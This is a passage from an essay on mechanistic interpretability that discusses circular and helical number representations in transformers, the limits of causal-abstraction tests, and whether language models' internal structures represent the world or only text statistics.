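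The weekday experiment also bypasses the calculation we most want to explain. Wurgaft and colleagues grouped the activations by answer in a late layer, which they chose so that the geometry would be complete. By that layer, the model has already computed that two days after Monday is Wednesday. Moving the activation to Friday replaces that answer, much as we could change the number on a calculator's display without learning how it adds. They acknowledge that all their experiments manipulate the output directly and that they have yet to manipulate the intermediate steps. To show that a network rotates a circle, researchers would need circuit studies to find the components that take in the starting day and rotate its representation.

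The researchers moved the activations along these curves themselves, but *The Shape of Beliefs* also includes an experiment in which the model changed its estimate without intervention. After 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, the list switched to numbers with a mean of 700 and the same spread. The model's predicted mean soon reached the new value, but its predictions became much more spread out on the way and took about 300 numbers to narrow again. Its activations left the curve that corresponds to a spread of 100 and rejoined it at the other end. This was a sensible response to surprising evidence, and it followed a different route from the one the researchers had used for steering.

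## Circuits that compute by transforming a structure

A network that only does clock arithmetic is small enough for researchers to trace most of its calculation. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this for a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers from 0 to 112, starting again from 0 after 112. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums, and it eventually got nearly all the others right too.

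### Adding angles

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network places the numbers on circles and adds them as angles. The same method works on the month circle used earlier, where January is at 30° and December is at 360°. To find the month five months after October, we add 150° to October's 300°. The total is 450°, which is a full turn plus 90°, the angle for March.

The network works with coordinates, not angles. A point at angle x on a circle of radius 1 has the coordinates (cos x, sin x), and two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates for a sum of angles:

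cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

October is at (0.5, −0.87) and five months at (−0.87, 0.5). The first identity gives 0 and the second gives 1, so the new point is (0, 1), which is March. The network then scores each possible answer by cos(x + y − z), where z is that answer's angle. March scores 1, February and April score 0.87, and September, directly opposite March on the circle, scores −1.

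With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and the runner-up 0.998, which are hard to tell apart reliably. The network therefore uses five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places apart, and adds up the scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the next number up about −2.

Several experiments support this account. Nanda and colleagues found that 433 of the 512 units in the network's hidden layer closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single circle. Replacing those units' activations with the formula's values did not affect accuracy. Removing the five circles' frequencies from the output reduced performance to chance. When the researchers kept only the parts of the formulas that stand for the sine and cosine of the sum, the network's loss (a measure of its error) fell by 77 per cent. This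 last result is hard to explain if the circles are a by-product, because restricting the network to the proposed operation improved its performance.

### The same circle, two calculations

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of small transformer to add numbers on a clock with 59 hours. One was standard. In the other, they fixed the attention, which moves information between tokens, so that it always weighted both inputs equally. Both networks placed the numbers on near-perfect circles, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that the standard one added angles, which they call the Clock algorithm, while the other used what they call the Pizza algorithm, which works inside the circle.

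The Pizza algorithm starts by averaging the two points. For October and five months, the average of (0.5, −0.87) and (−0.87, 0.5) is (−0.18, −0.18), which points toward 225°. Doubling that angle gives 450°, or 90°, which is March again. The average always points either toward half the total angle or in the exact opposite direction, and doubling either one gives the total angle. The network can double the angle without multiplying its inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and ordinary units compute absolute values easily. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by listing the layer's outputs for every input, without trying to explain its inner workings.

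The two algorithms should fail in different places. October (300°) and four months (120°) lie opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. The same is true of January and seven months. The answers should be February and August, but the averages are identical. More generally, the Pizza algorithm gives the right answer a score of

|cos((x − y)/2)|,

which is 0.26 for October and five months, while the Clock algorithm always gives it 1.

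Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the network with fixed attention. When they kept only one of its circles, the network got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and its accuracy dropped to zero for pairs of numbers a certain distance apart. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. The full network avoids the problem by using several circles, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one are closer together on another.

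That network also contained three further circles that contributed little to its answers. Accuracy was 99.7 per cent with the three main circles alone and 16.7 per cent with the three extra ones alone. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the extra circles helped with nearly opposite numbers early in training and later lost that role. If so, they are a real example of structure that training has bypassed.

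Researchers now disagree about whether trained networks use two algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined hundreds of their own. In the supposed Clock network, the inputs to the hidden units formed the same flat disc as in the Pizza network, the shape that adding the two points together would produce. They conclude that the Clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) still treats it as established that such networks turn addition into rotation.

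I think Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues have good evidence about the first step, but they also have to explain the clear difference that Zhong and colleagues measured in the two networks' outputs. Whichever group is right, both procedures take the same points to the same answer, so we can't tell which one a network uses by finding the circle. The researchers disagreed about the calculation even though they had the circles, the weights and a perfectly understood task.

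### Measuring a line of text

Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model, determines when to start a new line. Many texts in its training data, such as old emails and court rulings, have lines of limited width. To continue such a text, the model has to compute how many characters the current line contains, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word will fit. None of this is in its input, because tokens don't come with character counts.

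Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, wrapped prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters. The model usually put line breaks in the right places by the third line. They averaged its activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lay along a twisting curve, with six dimensions capturing 95 per cent of their variation. A linear probe could also read the count, with an R² of 0.985, so that result alone might have suggested that the model stores the count along a straight line.

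The curve matters because the model uses it to compare the current character count with the line width, which it stores at the previous line break. Certain attention heads make this comparison. Each head in a transformer takes dot products between the current token and earlier ones, and copies most from the tokens with the largest products. In these particular heads, the weights rotate the count and width curves relative to each other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width.

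A simplified version shows why this works. Suppose each character is worth 2° on a circle, so that a count of i is at 2i° and a width of w is at 2w°. If a head turns the count forward by 10°, the dot product is

cos(2w° − 2i° − 10°),

which is largest when w − i = 5. The head therefore responds most strongly when five characters are left, whether the line is 50 characters wide or 120. If the count and the width were single numbers on a straight line, their product would just keep growing as the line filled up.

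One such head can't measure the distance alone, because its output is similar whether 5 or 17 characters are left. The model adds the outputs of several heads with different offsets, which gives each distance its own place on a new curve. It then combines the space left with the length of the word it is about to write. These two quantities vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary ranked a place where the line should break above one where it shouldn't about 91 per cent of the time.

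Gurnee and colleagues tested the account by intervening on the model. In one prompt, the line had 42 of its maximum 50 characters, and the next word, "aluminum", would not fit. Replacing the six-dimensional pattern for 42 with the patterns for other counts changed whether the model broke the line. Erasing those six dimensions had a large effect only where a line break should have come next.

A lookup table with an entry for each count could pass the first of these tests. The weights are better evidence against a table, because a single rotation in them lines up the whole range of counts with the widths. The weights of a randomly chosen head in the same layer did not do this. As the analysis also predicted, different heads peaked at different distances from the end of the line.

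The researchers also used their account to mislead the model. Some of the counting heads respond to the characters "@@", which mark positions in records of changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" into the aluminium prompt drew these heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of a new one. Most of the 180 other pairs of characters they tried had only moderate effects. Inserting "@@" also affected the model's answers when they asked it which of two pieces of text was shorter. The count can evidently be wrong, and its errors affect behaviour in the way the account predicts.

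The study doesn't explain some steps, including how the model determines the line width when earlier lines differ in length. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and patching, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. A follow-up, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, found features in other models that respond most strongly at particular positions in a line. This suggests that those models use a similar code, but doesn't by itself show that they rotate it.

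### Numbers on a helix

Language models seem to use circles for ordinary addition, even though it does not wrap around. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three models represent a number as a helix, a curve that circles around while moving steadily in one direction as the number grows. According to the paper, the models use a version of the Clock algorithm to combine the helices for a and b into a helix for a + b. In one model, layers 14 to 18 build the new helix and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

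The main evidence is that a helix for a + b, with only nine parameters, describes the activations at some layers better than 27 principal components do. Patching also suggests that this helix affects the answer. This is good evidence that the models represent the sum on a helix, but weaker evidence that they compute it by adding angles, because the Pizza algorithm would also produce a point at the angle of the sum.

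### What Llama does with the months

In May 2026, Feucht and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1-8B also rotates the month circle. On questions spanning at most one full cycle, the model got 82 per cent right for months, 92 per cent for weekdays and 97 per cent for hours. Such scores depend on the model and the prompt. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026), which began its prompts with "Let's do some calendar math", reports 95 per cent on months for a Llama model, 85 per cent for Mistral and 70 per cent for Qwen.

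Instead of turning the month circle through 150°, Llama treats October as 10, adds 5 to get 15, and converts 15 to March. The addition takes place in layer 18, at the last token of the question. A probe could find the month circle at the word "October" in every layer, but could not reliably find a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25. By then the model had already done the sum. (The weekday curve that Wurgaft and colleagues steered along was later still, in layer 28.)

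The most direct evidence comes from moving the intermediate result between tasks. When Feucht and colleagues moved the relevant part of the activation from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, and sometimes 114, but never became more likely to name a month. If it had stored the result as a position on the month circle, 2 and 14 would have been the same, since both are February. Moving the intermediate result of 6 + 8 into a question about months made the model answer "February" about as often as it normally got such questions right.

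This also explains some of the model's failures. When it wrongly answered questions such as "twenty months after October", patching showed that it had still computed the right sum in 63 per cent of cases. It could add 10 and 20 but had trouble converting 30 to June.

Llama still uses circles, but the circles are of numbers. On one of them, ten steps make a full turn, so 10 is at 0° and 5 is at 180°. Their sum, 15, is also at 180°. Other circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 20, help distinguish 15 from its neighbours and from other numbers ending in 5. The 28 units fall into groups, one for each period, and each group's outputs add up to an arrow that points to the sum on its circle. Switching off all 28 reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the remaining units of this kind in the layer reduced it only to 86 per cent.

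To test the circles themselves, Feucht and colleagues fitted probes on ordinary addition and used them to change the sum in calendar questions. Setting the sum to 6 instead of 7 should turn the answer to "four months after March" from July into June, and the model's answers generally changed to the intended month. But the researchers had to make the change ten times the normal size, so later layers probably use other information too.

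These results don't rule out that the model uses the month circle. It has to convert "October" to 10 somehow, and it may do so by reading the point on the circle, as the lookup system did. Feucht and colleagues didn't study how it converts 15 back to March. They also tested only one model, and only on questions that count forwards. Llama might still use distances around the circle to calculate how many months separate July and September.

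### Manipulating a model or following a rule

The four criteria for manipulability give different results for these cases:

| Structure | Runs apart from input | Accepts hypothetical inputs | General transformation | Reuse across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles in the clock-arithmetic networks | No, one pass for each sum | Any pair of numbers | Yes, including for new pairs | No |
| Character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku | No, it follows the text | A next word not yet written | Yes, across line widths | Some evidence |
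| Number circles in Llama-3.1-8B | Not shown | Any month and number of months | Yes, with some errors | Yes, on four tasks |
| Month circle in Llama-3.1-8B | Not shown | Not shown | Not in the addition tested | Not shown |

The first three count as manipulable models under the definition used here, because the networks use them and transform them by a general operation. A sceptic might reply that a network trained only on clock arithmetic embodies a rule and has no model. The gears of a clock also keep the hours in order, and few people would say that they reason about time. The network follows a fixed path from two inputs to one output. It has learned to add, but we have no reason to think it could use the same circles to subtract, or to work out which of two numbers is closer to a third.

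The sceptic is right about how little the network can do. But a network can follow a rule either by operating on a model, as the rotating system did, or by looking up answers, as the lookup system did. Nanda and colleagues observed a network switch from recalling stored answers to using a circuit that adds angles. For about the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised answers. The circuit formed over the next 8,000 passes, while performance on new sums stayed poor. The network then discarded most of what it had memorised and began to generalise.

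*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) treats this kind of change as a sign of "principled understanding", in which a circuit that connects many facts replaces a memorised list of them. The term is reasonable for what the network gained on its one task, but it leaves open whether anything else in the network can use the circuit, which Clark and Karmiloff-Smith require for "knowledge to the system".

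The larger models do better here. Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the remaining space, and a further step compares that estimate with the length of a word the model has not yet written. Llama uses the same few units to add months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers, so its addition circuit is not tied to one kind of question. The step after the addition looks more specialised. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama could not reliably do explicit arithmetic modulo 12, although it has to do the equivalent whenever it turns 15 into March. The notation may have caused the failure. If it did not, a calendar answer combines an operation the model can use widely with one it can use only for the calendar.

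## How causal tests can mislead

Interventions are better evidence of use than probes, but they aren't proof on their own. The researcher chooses which part of an activation to change, and a sufficiently elaborate choice can produce almost any effect. The problem is clearest in causal abstraction, a method that compares a network with a simpler algorithm and requires interventions on the two to have matching effects. Researchers have obtained perfect scores on this test even with networks whose weights were random.

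### Comparing a network with an algorithm

The usual example is the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists use to test relational reasoning. A participant sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether both pairs have the same relation, either "same" or "different". The answer is yes for (star, star) and (moon, moon), because the objects match in both pairs. It is also yes for (cup, hat) and (moon, bell), because the objects differ in both pairs. It is no for (star, star) and (moon, bell), because the objects match only in the first pair.

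An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. B₁ records whether the first pair matches, B₂ records whether the second pair matches, and the answer is yes when B₁ and B₂ agree. To find out whether a network works this way, researchers take four steps:

1. They choose an alignment map, which says which network activations stand for B₁ and which for B₂.
2. They run the algorithm on one input, the base, but give B₁ the value it has for another input, the source. If the base is star, star, moon, moon and the source is cup, hat, moon, bell, B₁ changes to "different" while B₂ stays "same", so the answer becomes no.
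3. They make the same swap in the network, replacing the activations that stand for B₁ with those from the source. This is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching.
4. They check whether the network also answers no. The share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

In this example the correct answer to both inputs is yes, so a network that carried over the source's answer would fail. With only two possible answers, guessing would score about 50 per cent.

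The choice of alignment map can decide the result. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that reports whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1. Its two hidden units are

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and it answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. Take 0, 1 as the base and 1, 1 as the source. If we swap the first input's value, the algorithm answers "true". If we swap h₁, the sum is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network answers "false". But the hidden units are just the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate them back, swap the first coordinate and rotate again, the sum is 1.88 and the network agrees with the algorithm.

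Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, finds such a rotation automatically. It starts with a rotation, performs many swaps, and adjusts the rotation to reduce disagreements between the network's answers and the algorithm's. With this method, they found a perfect match between the equality algorithm and a trained network.

Even when a test gives a perfect score, the researchers may not have swapped what they think they swapped. In a second task, a language model judged whether one sentence implied another that differed by one word, such as "mammal" in place of "dog". The model perfectly matched an algorithm with a variable for whether the first word implies the second. But the part of the activation that seemed to represent this relation could be split into representations of the two words, so later processing might still have had to compute the relation. In the equality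 network, the parts for B₁ and B₂ could not be split into representations of the individual objects.

### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is empty if the alignment map can be arbitrarily complex. The map has to be reversible, so that researchers can translate an activation into the algorithm's variables, change one of them and translate back. If any reversible function will do, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five assumptions:

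- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- In every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and units to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

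These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost certainly holds for transformers with random starting weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in language models with large vocabularies, but it seems to hold in practice.

No two inputs share an activation, so each activation identifies its input and therefore everything the algorithm would compute from that input. The map built in the proof can recode each activation as a list of numbers, any one of which is enough to identify the input. One number stands for B₁ and another for B₂. If we replace the first number with the corresponding number from the source input, we get a list that no input produces.

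In the second stage, we choose how the map translates such lists back into activations. It can use any activation it has not already used. For each list, we work out what the algorithm would answer after the swap and pick an unused activation from which the network gives that answer. The third assumption guarantees that there is one.

The map thus already contains the result of every swap, and the network only has to turn the chosen activation into an output. This is a causal version of Newman's problem. Newman could give any collection of the right size a structure by listing suitable pairs, and we can give a network an algorithm's causal structure in the same way, by listing suitable activations.

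Many philosophers had hoped that causal requirements would prevent this. David Chalmers, for instance, answered Putnam's argument by requiring that a physical system have separate parts whose causal relations mirror those of the computation. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that the new theorem is a stronger version of the old triviality argument and probably affects all the earlier causal accounts.

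### Perfect scores without the ability

Because a proof that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it, Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks to serve as alignment maps. They first tested a network with three layers of 16 units on the equality task. With linear maps, the score for the algorithm with B₁ and B₂ fell substantially in the third layer, which might suggest that the network no longer stored the two comparisons separately there. With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, the score was nearly perfect in all three layers. The most complex maps also scored over 80 per cent on a network with random weights.

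The second task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm uses one variable to record whether the names come in the order A, B, A or A, B, B, then answers with the name that appeared only once. Only the larger two of four Pythia language models, which ranged from 31 to 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet complex maps matched the algorithm perfectly to all four models when their weights were still random.

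The theorem doesn't cover these random networks, because they can't do the task, and that makes the result more worrying in practice. The map was trained on a million swaps, each paired with the algorithm's answer, and it evidently learned to insert activations that produced those answers.

Even complex maps did not always succeed. A third algorithm for the equality task copies the first object and does all the comparing at the end, and its score stayed near 50 per cent. When Sutter and colleagues trained a complex map for this algorithm on 1,000 examples, it fitted them with over 99 per cent accuracy, but with 1.28 million examples it never got above 55 per cent. They conclude that the map was probably too small for the function it had to learn.

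In these experiments, reversible networks with many layers learned the maps well for every algorithm except the third. Geiger, Harding and Icard's claim that the maps were strikingly difficult to find, and that even these networks couldn't learn them, is therefore true only of the third algorithm.

### Restricting the map

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps. A network's units compute weighted sums, so later layers can easily read linearly encoded information. A linear map is also less able to do the task itself.

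Sutter and colleagues ran a test in which they knew the right answer. The task was to compute "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", where P, Q and R say whether each of three pairs of objects matches. One algorithm evaluates the two brackets first. Another evaluates "P or R" and combines the result with Q. They trained one network to store the values of the two brackets in its second layer. With linear maps, the bracket algorithm scored 100 per cent in that layer and the other algorithm scored about 75 per cent. With complex maps, the difference almost disappeared. A network trained on the other algorithm gave similar results.

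This is good evidence that restricting the map helps. But the test favoured linear maps, because Sutter and colleagues had trained the networks to keep each variable in its own units, the easiest arrangement to find with a linear map. Networks don't always do this on their own. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols by storing each symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's size. A linear map can't separate several symbols stored this way, so a researcher using one might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't store them.

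The restriction also assumes an answer to a question researchers want to investigate. If they search only for linear encodings, finding some doesn't show how common other encodings are. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no pretrained large language model with a non-linear encoding of a causal variable, but most of the searches they describe assume linearity. The month circle is not a counterexample, because a linear map can isolate the plane the circle lies in and swap both coordinates together.

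Even a linear map may learn part of the task. In the experiments with names, a linear map sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did.

### Complexity, new inputs and good explanations

We could instead allow any map but penalise complexity. However, if a rotation scores 85 per cent and an eight-layer map scores 99, nobody has a principled rule for deciding whether the extra 14 points justify the extra layers. Researchers had the same argument about probes, with control tasks as one of several proposals, and according to Sutter and colleagues, the argument was never resolved.

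One of their results seems to favour the simpler map. As the largest Pythia model learned the task with names, the linear map's score rose with the model's performance, whereas the eight-layer map's score was almost perfect from the start. Their intuition is that this points to linear encoding, but they say they can't justify it formally.

The algorithm that most accurately describes a network is not always the one we want. Suppose a network follows the equality algorithm except that it treats one pair of different objects as the same. An algorithm with that mistake built in would match the network perfectly. But the network would then be following its algorithm correctly, so we could no longer say that it misrepresents the pair. Harding's third criterion requires that misrepresentation be possible. Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that talk of misrepresentation seems to depend on sometimes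 preferring a less accurate algorithm, perhaps because it is simpler.

A more practical reply is to require that the map work on new inputs. In the main experiment with names, the test sentences were new but used names from the maps' training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on new names, the maps could no longer align the algorithm with a random network. On the fully trained model, the complex map still scored 100 per cent and the linear map did reasonably well.

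Testing a map on new inputs can clearly separate a trained network from a random one, but the test's usefulness depends on which inputs are new. Maps for the equality task scored over 80 per cent on random networks even though the test objects were newly generated. Success on new inputs also may not show which of two algorithms a trained network follows. On test data, complex maps fitted both ways of computing "(P and Q) or (Q and R)".

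Geiger, Harding and Icard instead accept the theorem's conclusion. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm under any reversible map, because we can use the map to control the network as the algorithm predicts. But the map may not provide a good explanation. We usually want to know what a system will do in untested situations or after more training, and a contrived map doesn't help with that.

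Their example is a circuit for the equality task with two intermediate components. The first component checks whether the first pair matches, and the second computes the final answer directly from all four objects. Nothing in the circuit compares the second pair by itself. But we can define B₂ as whether the two components give the same output, because if the first pair matches and the answer is yes, the second pair must match too. Under this definition, the circuit implements the original algorithm. But to set B₁, we have to fix the first component and rewire the second so that it ignores the first pair.

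If the second pair can contain arrows instead of faces, a system with a separate component for B₂ only needs to feed the arrows into that component. The circuit has no such component, so the algorithm gives us no reason to expect the circuit to handle arrows. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore want explanations to use vehicles that are "native to how the system works". They cite a study by Huang and colleagues (2025) in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict a model's performance on altered tasks, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira.

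This reply fits the reason for caring about use, which was to predict, edit and monitor networks. But it leaves "native" vague. The right restriction on maps may differ between kinds of system and task, and researchers mostly lack the understanding of how networks learn that they would need to find it. The reply also makes the answer depend partly on what we want to explain.

### Activations that never occur

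Interchange interventions use only values that real inputs have produced, but they can combine those values in ways that no real input does. For example, if January is at 30 degrees on the circle of months and April is at 120, their coordinates are (0.87, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.87). If a map treats the horizontal coordinate as a separate variable, replacing January's with April's gives (−0.5, 0.5), a point inside the circle, 0.71 from the centre. The network was never trained on such a point, so its response may tell us little about how it handles real months. The straight-line steering described earlier had a similar problem.

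The theorem depends on this freedom, because its map sends every new combination to an activation that the layer reaches only when someone intervenes there. But banning all such activations would rule out useful tests. Placing an activation halfway between March and April was one way to tell a rotating system from a lookup table, and it worked because no real month is there. The response to an unnatural activation is useful evidence when a hypothesis predicts it in advance, but much weaker evidence when researchers have fitted the map to produce it.

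### Dormant pathways

Even a linear map can produce an effect through a normally inactive part of the network. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) called this an interpretability illusion, and Sutter and colleagues summarise the dispute that followed.

A small invented network shows how a causal test can mislead. It has three units and takes an input of +1 or −1. Unit *a* copies the input, but nothing reads it. Unit *b* is always 0. Unit *c* also copies the input, and the output is 2*b* + *c*. On ordinary inputs the output therefore equals *c*, and *a* and *b* contribute nothing.

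Suppose a researcher swaps the component of the activation along the diagonal between *a* and *b*, with −1 as the base and +1 as the source. The swap adds 1 to both units, so *a* goes from −1 to 0 and *b* from 0 to 1. The output becomes 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, which is what the source would give. The reverse swap works too, so the test gives the diagonal a perfect score as the place where the network stores its input. But the diagonal only combines the two units. Unit *a* carries the input but has no effect on the output, and *b*, which does affect the output, carries no information about the input.

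In a published reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method rather than a basic flaw in it, and that whether they are illusions depends on what we mean by a cause. This is partly right, because moving the activation along the diagonal does change the output, which may be all that someone who wants to steer the network needs. But the ordinary output doesn't depend on the diagonal, so the experiment leads to the wrong conclusion about what the network uses.

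### Checks that make a claim of use credible

Researchers can detect many of these errors with controls that are fairly easy to run. They can fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights and to a rival algorithm for the same task. A high score is weak evidence if either control scores about as high. They can also test the map on names, objects or tasks that it was not fitted to, and check whether the altered activations are close to ones that real inputs produce.

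Researchers can detect a dormant pathway by swapping the parts of a direction separately. In the invented network, swapping *a* alone has no effect because nothing reads it, and swapping *b* alone has no effect because it is 0 in both runs. Swapping *c* alone changes the output. A better test is to trace which later components read the structure on ordinary inputs, as the study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku did.

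A test of a claim about geometry also needs rival algorithms that predict different intermediate results. If the only variable is "month", a lookup table and a system that rotates a circle would both score 100 per cent. Feucht and colleagues could distinguish their hypotheses about Llama because one predicted that the intermediate result would be an ordinary sum and the other predicted a position on the month circle.

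Their edits to the number circles pass one of the checks above, because probes fitted on ordinary addition can't have learned the calendar answers. But the edits had to be much larger than normal, which may have pushed the activations well outside their usual range.

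## Whether the structure is about the world or about text

Suppose a language model places "violet" near "purple" and far from "olive" in its activation space, and uses those distances to answer questions about colours. The distances match both how similar the colours look and how people write, since "violet" and "purple" tend to occur in similar sentences. Does the model represent colours, or only the use of colour words?

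### Colour words and colours

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) measured the match for colours in three early text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They described the colours with CIELAB, a standard space that gives each colour a lightness, a position between red and green, and a position between blue and yellow, so that the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. In an earlier study, 51 people had named 330 colour samples, and Abdou and colleagues placed each colour word at the average position of the samples given that name. They then put the words into simple sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and averaged the activations for each word.

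Researchers compared the similarities between the 18 most common colour words in each model with the similarities between the colours themselves. BERT's best layer scored 0.24, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same ranking. For any two pairs of colours, the two sets of similarities give the same answer about which pair is more alike roughly 62 per cent of the time. The match is weak, but no significant match remained when the researchers shuffled the colours.

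Much simpler methods did nearly as well. FastText's static word embeddings scored 0.23, and the best table of co-occurrence statistics scored 0.17. The researchers also fitted a linear map from words to colours and subtracted the score for shuffled colours. This gave 0.76 for BERT and 0.70 to 0.72 for the tables. Abdou and colleagues call the language models markedly better, but on these figures counting words is enough to get most of the match.

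Colour words also matched their colours less well if they occurred more in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", and better if they more often modified a noun. We would expect this if the models had learned only how people use the words. We would also expect it if they had learned about colours from text, because a phrase like "Black Death" gives little information about what black looks like.

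Williams uses the study to illustrate a general confound. The activations may match colour space only because both match a third structure, the statistics of colour words. The model may exploit its match with those statistics, in which case its match with the colours is a side effect. Unlike the frog's match with the asteroids, the match with the colours would not be a coincidence, because people choose colour words by looking at colours. Whatever improves one match will therefore usually improve the other, which makes the confound hard to remove. Abdou and colleagues did not intervene on the models either, so their study does not show whether the models use these distances at all.

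### An eavesdropping octopus

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument that a model can't learn from text alone how words relate to the world. They imagine two English speakers on separate desert islands who exchange messages by undersea telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders in the other's place. Its replies may seem sensible, but it has never come across a coconut and can't connect the signal "coconut" with one. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus doesn't understand the messages, and that a model trained only on text is in the same position.

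Williams points out that the octopus argument is most persuasive if only causal contact can give a state its content. If structural correspondence can also do so, the octopus might represent the islands without ever visiting them, by building up a pattern of states that matches them. But the same pattern would also match the messages, so the correspondence alone would not settle which of the two it represents.

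The intuition about the octopus is not decisive. Abdou and colleagues cite research in which people born blind showed a striking understanding of which colours are similar. These people can't have learned it by looking, yet we would readily say they have beliefs about colours. Bender and Koller could answer that a blind person has handled and bought coloured things, and can ask a friend which apple is red, whereas the octopus can do nothing comparable.

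Recent sceptics develop that answer, and they can accept that a model contains rich structure. For *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a world model is "a representation without a practice", so making it richer brings it no closer to meaning. People mean coconuts by "coconut" because they pick them, eat them, trade them and correct each other's mistakes about them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, on theories that locate meaning partly outside the speaker, meaning depends on embodied action, social participation and inquiry that aims at truth. On such a view, a map of the world found inside a network would not be about anything, because the network would lack the activities needed to make it so.

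### What counts as success

Williams thinks that whether a structure represents the world or text depends on success relevance. A structure can represent the world if it helps the model succeed because it matches the world, but if it helps because it matches the statistics of text, it represents those statistics. We therefore have to know what the model's task is, and its outputs fit more than one description of that task.

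His example is a model that gives Warsaw as the capital of Poland. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and nobody retrains the model. For a while most people still write "Warsaw", and so does the model. It now fails if its task is to name the capital, but still succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. Nothing inside the model has changed, so we can't choose between these two descriptions of its task just by examining its circuits.

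Following Shea, Williams looks instead at the model's history. A system's task is to produce the kinds of outcome that reinforced its behaviour. Pre-training on existing text rewards a model only for the probability it gave to the token that came next, so the truth of the text makes no difference. If most of the training texts called Sydney the capital of Australia, pre-training would reward "Sydney".

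Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further training. If the raters reject "Sydney" because it is false, its falsity helps cause the change in the weights. Williams concludes that models trained this way can have the task of giving true answers.

Millière and Buckner report a similar argument by Mollo and Millière, which implies that cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world, because representation depends on whether training selected internal states for tracking the world. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Mollo and Millière also accept that some models can meet this condition in limited domains without human feedback.

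Even when we know the task, we may not know what a given structure represents. Williams allows that a model whose only task is prediction might represent the real capitals as a step towards predicting text. To continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography, for example, it could start from the true capital and replace it with a likely mistake. Conversely, a model rewarded for true answers during training might rely on word statistics, because the most common answer is usually the right one.

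### Raters, tests and tools

Human feedback connects a model to the facts only through what the raters believe. If Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, raters who had not yet heard the news would reward "Warsaw" and mark down "Kraków". Training would then select for agreement with the raters, even where they are wrong.

Developers now also train leading models on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems and code that has to pass tests. Code that sorts a list wrongly fails its test even if every rater thinks it is correct. By Williams's reasoning, these tasks depend on the facts, but mostly on facts about numbers and programs. Such training gives little reason to think that the model's states for "Warsaw" represent a city.

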